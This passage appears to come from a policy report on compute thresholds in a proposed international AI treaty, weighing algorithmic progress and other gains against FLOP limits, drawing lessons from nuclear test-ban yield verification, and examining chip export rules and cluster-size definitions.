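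They then compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold saving to the Transformer. They attribute another 3.7-fold saving to a later discovery about how to divide computation between a larger model and more data. In total they can reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

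If most progress is of this kind, much of what earlier studies measured as a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues infer that regulatory limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because developers could not exploit such ideas fully and because a good idea may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Their result would also lengthen the times in the table. Such ideas save less compute in smaller runs, so the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² more slowly than a constant r implies.

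The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The experiments also leave out the reinforcement learning behind recent gains. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the budget at which the 3,360-fold improvement was calculated, so gains on that scale would remain available under the draft.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett counts large and small innovations equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues weight them by effect. Both studies include the Transformer. It accounts for 72% of the improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, but Barnett estimates that its inventors used just 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A compute cap could have limited how much anyone gained from the Transformer, but neither of the MIRI draft's thresholds would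 have prevented its invention.

### Gains that never enter the training total

**Better data.** The operation count is the same whether a model trains on carefully chosen text or on junk. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public text collections and model-building recipes, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined rate was only 1.57-fold a year, but they used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for each run and did not study synthetic data or post-training. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. If data does matter this much at the frontier, capability could still rise under a fixed threshold even if a government froze every model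 design and training procedure.

**Reinforcement learning.** The thresholds discussed earlier count post-training computation, but each operation may add far more capability there than in pre-training. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the move to these models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would have. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, most prominently xAI on Grok 4, but they publish too little about that spending for outsiders to estimate how quickly its efficiency is improving.

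**Inference.** A user can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best, and none of the compute this uses counts towards a training threshold. The earlier model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much compute on one difficult question would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is roughly an hour's work for a single H100 and about a millionth of MIRI's ceiling for training.

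*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at inference could raise a model from below a threshold to the level of those above it, but adds that a model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Scher thinks inference costs matter little for catastrophic misuse, citing an experiment in which a successful cyberattack cost about $24. The reader who criticised Scher's method replied that cost still matters for more demanding work, where today's models are only just useful.

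**Distillation**, which trains a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs, can save a great deal of computation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training computation. A student is normally no more capable than its teacher, so distillation is a greater problem for rules against the spread of dangerous models than for a ban on superintelligence.

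### Critics and defenders of compute thresholds

Some writers on AI law call this problem governance misspecification. A rule uses something measurable as a proxy for what its drafters care about, but the proxy becomes less accurate until people can comply fully without serving the rule's purpose. A compute threshold uses training computation as a proxy for dangerous capability, which the rule is meant to limit.

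The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds written into law are unlikely to reduce risk.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover models that raise little concern, because frontier training runs keep growing and the amount of compute that once marked the frontier becomes ordinary. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators could then be examining dozens of unremarkable models while missing a dangerous one trained with less compute.

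Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker raises real difficulties but misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They would use a threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards were necessary. A first filter must be usable early and at little expense, and training compute suits this better than the alternatives. The developer can estimate it before training, and the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. It is also roughly proportional to cost, so small developers mostly avoid the burden. Nobody can estimate a model's risk directly before it exists, although such an estimate would be more accurate.

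Heim and Koessler accept that algorithmic progress weakens the link between computation and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually. They also recommend counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation. Both judgments are now dated. The standard estimate of algorithmic progress when they wrote was threefold a year, and reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. A compute threshold is still justified as a filter if officials revise it often, because even a somewhat outdated filter can bring most frontier models to their attention.

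Heim and Koessler say that computation alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They would allow precautionary measures based on computation if regulators could lift them once a model proved harmless. This reasoning gives much less support to a treaty that prohibits everything above a fixed number, as MIRI's ceiling does, because the prohibition applies before any such test. MIRI argues that computation tracks capability more closely when an agreement also restricts algorithmic research, so its defence of the ceiling depends on those restrictions working.

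### Can a threshold keep up?

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold every year. To do this automatically, the parties would have to agree on a rate, and the published estimates differ too much to settle one. If the parties assumed threefold progress a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. If the true rate were sixteenfold, it should have fallen to 3.9 × 10²¹, so the ceiling would allow developers 28 times as much computation as the drafters intended.

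Officials could instead adjust the threshold based on measured capability. In simulations by Ho and colleagues (2025), their benchmark scale detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate, so it would be a poor trigger for automatic changes to a treaty.

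A falling threshold eventually covers ordinary users as well. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed can perform 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so a prohibition set below that level would ban small projects that no inspector could find. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise thresholds, for instance if models above them prove safe or society becomes better at withstanding attacks. If a law requires reports on models above the threshold, the growing number of those models adds to the pressure to raise it.

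Regulators could also count "effective compute", the actual computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. This would follow capability more closely, but they would have to agree on the size of the gain from each method. Gundlach and colleagues suggest there may be no single answer. The efficiency of successive Transformers appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it does not rise at all when measured against a standard Transformer from the same period.

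Adding capability tests would help with distillation and better data, because evaluators test the finished model however its developer made it. They can also give the model ample computation at inference, but a pass at that level does not guarantee safety if a user later applies more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers adding a lower threshold beside one of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a rule that accounted for inference would have to depend on how people used a model as well as how its developer trained it. Capability tests fit well into a system of audits, but in a system meant to stop dangerous models before they exist, they can mainly show that the threshold was too high.

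The remaining way to fix the threshold is to slow algorithmic progress by limiting research, as the MIRI draft proposes. The limits would have to be very effective. If they cut progress to 1.5-fold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would still fall 100-fold in 11 years. MIRI's halt could last decades, and to keep the fall below 100-fold over 30 years, progress would have to stay under 1.17-fold a year.

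MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using methods from before the agreement. It is also gambling that illicit research will not make 10²² FLOP enough. The evidence from Patel and Han suggests that limits on research would have to cover training data as well as algorithms, and MIRI says its draft restricts data improvements only to some extent. Monitoring chips would not be enough to enforce these limits, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's list.

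## What the nuclear yield limit shows about numerical thresholds

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty is a close precedent for a compute threshold because it set a numerical limit on the size of an experiment and allowed smaller ones. Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after a long argument about whether anyone could measure compliance.

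### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers in other countries could detect an underground explosion, but seismologists could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, according to an article on verifying AI limits in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine. The article describes each number, neither of which came from a seismologist, as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy.

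The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* describes how the disagreement over inspections, still unresolved in 1974, led the two governments to try another partial limit. Under the protocol to the 1974 treaty, each side could test weapons only at designated sites and had to tell the other their boundaries and geology. Each also had to supply data on two calibration shots, explosions of disclosed yield, for every geologically distinct testing area. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, so that neither side could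 pass off a large weapon test as a civil one. It also capped the total yield of a group of explosions at 1,500 kilotons.

### From seismic magnitude to yield

The fullest public account of how the United States checked the limit is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which the agency wrote for Congress. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and a distant station can calculate a magnitude, m, from the first of them:

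m = log₁₀(A / T) + B

Here A is the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of that wave, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists then convert the average magnitude from many stations, m, into a yield, Y, in kilotons, using the equation m = a + b × log₁₀(Y). They find a and b by fitting the equation to explosions of known yield.

For Nevada this was fairly easy, because the United States had published the yields of enough of its own tests, as Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in Physics Today. The Soviet Union had announced only a few. The constants differ from place to place because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Murphy published this relation in 1981 for Nevada explosions below the water table:

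m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)

For Semipalatinsk, Ringdal and colleagues arrived at this one in 1992:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Suppose the Soviet Union had exploded a 100-kiloton device at Semipalatinsk, well within the limit. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would calculate log₁₀(Y) = (5.95 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.51, which gives a yield of about 320 kilotons, more than twice the limit. With those constants, every Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

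American analysts knew about this problem and subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes, but its size was disputed. The evidence reviewed by the Office of Technology Assessment pointed to a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the sites. An error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third, enough to make a 150-kiloton test look like a 200-kiloton one. Panels of seismologists repeatedly told the US government that its correction was too small, and the government raised it several times.

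### The accusations of the 1980s

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Officials argued mainly that several Soviet tests had produced much higher seismic magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which suggested that the Soviet Union had first kept to the limit and then abandoned it.

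The first argument depended on the bias correction. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, yields estimated from the first seismic waves ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface waves, where stations had recorded them, reduced the highest estimate to 161. Errors of this size are normal even if every test complies with the limit. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but the same method put about as many American tests above that level. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

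The growth in yields also had innocent explanations. A similar pattern had appeared in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site. Moscow had also offered to let Americans calibrate the Semipalatinsk site. The agency pointed out that this would have been unwise for a government that had been cheating, because calibration would also improve the yield estimates for past tests.

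Officials usually described the seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. A Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore "with 95 percent probability" have had a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would register as 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance that three such tests would all do so was about 1 in 64,000.

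This reasoning works only for random errors, which differ from test to test and which a cheating government can't predict. A systematic error, such as a wrong bias correction, shifts every estimate in the same direction, and a government that knew about it could exploit it. The agency therefore considered calibrating the site much more important than reducing random scatter.

Scatter in the measurements still made accusations likely. If a country conducted 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, a system with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have a 92% chance of measuring at least one at 225 kilotons or more. Weapon designers also can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments had an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcement to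 police ignoring readings slightly over a speed limit. By that standard, a measured yield would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to indicate a likely violation.

### Measuring at the test site

The Senate had declined to approve the treaty partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck "in Senate limbo" during the Reagan years. Yet the two countries were to exchange calibration data, which would have improved the measurements, only after ratification. Many experts also doubted that the data would be very useful, because the treaty gave the United States no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

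The Reagan administration's answer was to measure tests on site with the CORRTEX system. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion progressively crushes the cable, shortening its working length. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which happens faster in a larger explosion. The distance between the holes must be exact because an error of one metre changes an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons. Officials gave the method an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

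A factor of 1.3 became their new standard for adequate verification. In 1974 they had accepted the equivalent of a factor of 2.5 on the same statistical basis, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported a widespread belief that they had chosen 1.3 only because CORRTEX could achieve it. The agency thought that seismic methods could do equally well once the test site had been calibrated. It saw CORRTEX as a useful way to calibrate the site, after which the foreign technicians could leave. CORRTEX could not help find a secret test, because it requires the host to announce the explosion and let foreigners drill next to it.

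In August and September 1988, each side measured a test at the other's site. The measurements confirmed that tests at Semipalatinsk registered higher magnitudes than tests of the same yield in Nevada. In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for past tests, and adding them to the Western data barely changed the relation between magnitude and yield. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that let each measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force six months later.

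Seismologists had thus been broadly right about Soviet compliance before any foreigner visited the site. On-site measurement provided evidence that sceptical officials would accept, but it took 16 years to obtain.

### A limit of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no numerical limit. It prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that it "does not define what an explosion is". According to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five recognised nuclear powers settled important questions about the treaty's scope among themselves during the negotiations.

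The United States reads the treaty as prohibiting any explosion that sets off a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Its scientists still detonate conventional explosives around nuclear material in "subcritical" experiments, which don't start such a reaction. Lewis thinks China and Russia may read the treaty as permitting small chain reactions. A rule that seems to need no threshold has therefore led to a dispute about what counts as zero yield.

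On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he also repeated an American finding that Russia had conducted "supercritical" tests. China denied the accusation. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on that date, but added that the network can detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

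American officials later cited a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nor test site, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The monitoring organisation called the data insufficient to confirm a test, according to Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*, which relays a Reuters report. DiNanno alleges that China used "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that this could weaken a signal by a factor of 70. The Semipalatinsk relation gives a yield of about 5 tons for an ordinary explosion of magnitude 2.75 and about 1,500 tons for a fully decoupled one. These estimates are rough, because they extend the relation far below the yields it was meant for and Lop Nor's geology may differ. Without access to the site, outsiders would struggle to prove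 what caused the signal or how large any explosion was.

The treaty provides ways to investigate such a charge, but they apply only once it enters into force. That would require ratification by the United States and China, which have only signed it, and by Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Trump has called for American testing to resume "on an equal basis". On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie,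 2026) reported that the United States was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

### What carries over to a limit on FLOP

The seismic bias has a close equivalent in computing. An inspector who estimates a training run from its hardware use, without the developer's detailed records, has to assume what share of peak speed the chips reached. Suppose a company runs 700 H100s for 43 days at 30% of peak. The run uses about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴. An inspector who assumes 40% will calculate 1.04 × 10²⁴ and report a violation, and will make the same mistake about every similar run.

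Just as the superpowers calibrated their test sites, the parties could calibrate a cluster by timing a job of known size on it. They would have to repeat this whenever the company changed its chips or software. Inspectors would also need to check the job themselves, because a company that deliberately ran it inefficiently could make its later runs look smaller than they were.

Tolerances carry over less well to training limits, because a weapon designer learns the exact yield only after the explosion, while a developer can count operations during a run and stop before the limit. There is therefore little reason to excuse an accidental overshoot. Inspectors would still need a margin for their own errors and for disagreements about which operations count. If they applied the same margin as the speed-limit comparison, they would treat a measured total of about 1.2 or 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations as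 evidence that a developer had exceeded a 10²⁴ ceiling. Negotiators should agree on such a figure in advance, because the American experience suggests that each side's standard of proof will otherwise shift with its opinion of the treaty and with the latest measuring equipment.

The Office of Technology Assessment recommended, from a verification standpoint, starting with a limit that existing methods could check and lowering it as monitoring improved. It suggested 10 kilotons, with a network designed to monitor explosions down to 1 or 2 kilotons. An equivalent AI agreement would start by limiting very large runs, perhaps at 10²⁶ FLOP, and lower the threshold as inspectors gained experience. MIRI rejects this order because it thinks a run well below 10²⁶ FLOP might already be dangerous. The Office accepted that drafters could have good reasons to set a limit lower than they can verify, if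 they judge that the benefits outweigh the damage from undetected cheating. For superintelligence, MIRI considers that damage unlimited, so it can't dismiss small violations as a test-ban supporter might dismiss a 100-ton explosion.

The yield limit also had a modest effect on weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the test treaties in force or observed by 1988 had not prevented designers from developing new types of warheads. Designers worked within the 150-kiloton limit, much as AI researchers could keep improving their methods within a FLOP limit.

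More accurate measurement can also reveal more secrets. Analysing the radioactive debris was the most exact way to measure a yield, to within about 10%, but it could reveal how the weapon worked. The United States did not routinely use this method on Soviet tests. Detailed logs of a training run would likewise show its size but could expose the developer's methods. The War on the Rocks article, which considers a US-China agreement to declare all runs above a compute threshold, warns that even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. It adds that better AI tools would extract more information from such reports.

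The greatest difference is that a nuclear explosion produces a signal that other countries can detect without the testing government's cooperation. The signal also indicates the explosion's size, so the United States could estimate Soviet yields for 14 years without access to the test site. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but the chips inside could be training a new model or running an old one. To learn how many operations went into training, another government would need the operator's logs or chips that report their own use, and it could get either only with the host country's consent. A FLOP treaty would therefore need from its first day the kind of access that the two superpowers accepted only in 1990.

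## AI's lack of a clear hardware boundary

Many arms control agreements limit objects that an inspector can recognise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. As Scher and colleagues recount, the treaty let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Inspectors didn't need to go inside the plants, because a missile of that size can only leave in a large vehicle.

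Enriched uranium is easier to hide than a missile, but a laboratory can measure how enriched it is. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, reactor fuel usually 3% to 5%, and weapons material about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce fuel or weapons material, so an inspector can't tell which they are making by looking at them, but can by testing a sample of their output.

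Restricted AI work can use the same hardware as permitted work. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. They perform many multiplications at once, which is useful for drawing a scene, simulating the weather, training a model or running one. A data centre can switch from answering a chatbot's users to training its successor by loading different software, so an inspector who opened the cabinets would find the same chips either way.

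The finished model is a file, so it is even harder to control than the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training places copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Chips are physical and countable, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Drafters still have to specify which chips a rule covers, and how many.

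### Limits on individual chips

The United States has tried to define restricted AI hardware by the performance of individual chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China any chip that reached limits on both calculating speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. It modified the H100 in a similar way, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the resulting H800s.

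In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test. Its main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which the MIRI draft also uses:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it is about twice as fast, so its TPP is about the same.

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and lower limits applied to chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with this rule, giving it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its type would have needed a licence. The H20 calculates at 15% of the H100's speed, but it has more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80, and reads it faster, which helps with inference. The US government extended the licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025 and agreed a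 few months later to let sales resume.

The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a video game card with a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia released a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia complied with the rules as written. A treaty that limited the performance of each chip would encourage the same response, and buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

### The covered chip cluster

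The MIRI draft instead counts the total capacity of a group of chips. Scher and colleagues say there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, although today's AI chips are easy to tell from chips such as those in smartphones by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Their rule applies to any large enough group of chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI.

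A group of chips is a covered chip cluster if its capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, which is a combined TPP of 253,184, or if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a task together at any speed. The owner of a covered chip cluster must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The draft sets the link threshold at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so a fast home connection would not by itself put two people's computers in the same group.

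Adding up chips' capacity removes most of the advantage of designing a weaker chip. Under the capacity test alone, an owner could keep 106 H20s without declaring them, but just 14 exceed the memory limit, with a total of 1,344 gigabytes. The version of the treaty on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has no memory test and would exempt all 106. Scher and colleagues intend the test to hinder illicit training across several sites. Chips have to hold the model's parameters during training, along with further numbers for each parameter, so a cap on memory limits the size of model that a small site can handle.

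The figure of 16 comes from the time a group of chips would need to reach the draft's training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and chips that achieve half their peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The speed of the cluster is then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

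At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored threshold in a week, but reaching the prohibited one would be impractical.

The margin is smaller for post-training, because the same cluster reaches the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. If developers learned to train entirely at that precision, a cluster with the same TPP could perform twice as many operations per second. The draft counts each operation in full, so the two-year margin would shrink to one year.

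### Who would be caught and who spared

In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody would cross the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. Two servers with eight H100s each are not covered because they total exactly 16, but three in the same building are. The definition also covers a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 AI chips, and every supercomputer, whatever its owner uses it for. A university that simulates proteins on 24 H100s therefore has the same duty to declare them as a company that trains chatbots.

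The draft is less reassuring about graphics cards. It counts hardware designed for other purposes if owners can effectively repurpose it for AI, and 48 RTX 4090s in one building would exceed the capacity limit. An animation studio or a large internet café could have that many. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to deal with such cases.

Covered owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

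Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but they set a higher limit at first, partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The legal limit is therefore far below the size that inspectors can expect to detect.

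### Other cluster and speed limits

President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. It defined these as machines in a single data centre, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order did not specify the numerical precision of these operations. The threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about 50,000 at 8 bits.

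The single-data-centre condition would have let a company avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring sites. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule dropped this condition, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal also raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections that the order covered. The department expected to update its technical conditions as technology advanced (Federal Register, 2024).

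A different order, the White House's July 2025 *Executive Order Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines large AI sites by their electricity use. It aims to speed up permits for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data. Outsiders can estimate electrical load more easily than chip capacity, but the definition doesn't separate training from the other uses.

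Two of the treaty proposals discussed earlier also limit the speed of clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher, at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. A speed limit complements a limit on total computation, because a run's duration is its total computation divided by the cluster's speed. The table shows how long a cluster at each rule's lower speed limit, running at peak 16-bit speed, would take to reach that rule's training thresholds.

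| Rule | Lower speed limit, in H100s | Time to the reporting, monitoring or licensing threshold | Time to the prohibited total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 16 | 7.3 days (10²² FLOP) | 2 years (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 | 3.2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) | 317 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 | 116 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 32 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| US order of 2023 | About 100,000 | 12 days (10²⁶ FLOP) | No prohibition |

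The proposal by Miotti and colleagues leaves the widest margin between the clusters it exempts and its own compute ceiling. Someone who secretly combined a hundred exempt clusters would still need over three years to reach that ceiling. However, the ceiling is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster exempt under Aguirre's proposal could reach in 12 days.

The upper speed limits can also restrict developers more than the limits on total computation do. Under Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a licensed cluster could perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. It would need more than a year and a half at peak speed to match Grok 4's estimated training computation, although their limit on total computation would allow a training run of that size.

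An inspector can work out a cluster's maximum speed by identifying and counting its chips, but checking its total computation requires a record of what the chips have done. However, a speed limit also applies to harmless work. A company can fairly easily divide its chatbot's users among several smaller clusters because each conversation is separate, but some scientific simulations need one large machine.

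### Work spread over many small sites

A boundary based on cluster size is weakest against training spread over many sites, each small enough to escape monitoring. If ten sites with 16 H100s each could train together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, instead of the two years one site would need. In practice, slow connections between sites would cause some loss. Researchers are working to reduce it, partly for the legitimate reason that companies want to train models across several data centres. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish such work.

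The MIRI draft prohibits this. It counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, however slow the links between them, and forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A violation would be hard to discover, because each site looks lawful on its own and an inspector would have to show that the sites were cooperating. The US order, which applied only to clusters in a single data centre with fast links, would not have covered such an arrangement even if officials had known about it.

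Barnett considers several responses. A memory limit like the one in the MIRI draft might be enough. If not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though they would then have to track many more owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for the operations directly. The regime would also restrict research into better distributed training, so some people with no interest in a secret project would have a reason to object to the regime.

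### What could erode the boundary

*The Closing Window* examines which developments would make a regime like the MIRI draft unworkable. Barnett rates each development by how hard it would be to reverse. The ratings are qualitative, without dates or probabilities, and Barnett works at MIRI, which favours early restrictions, but the reasons for the ratings can be assessed separately.

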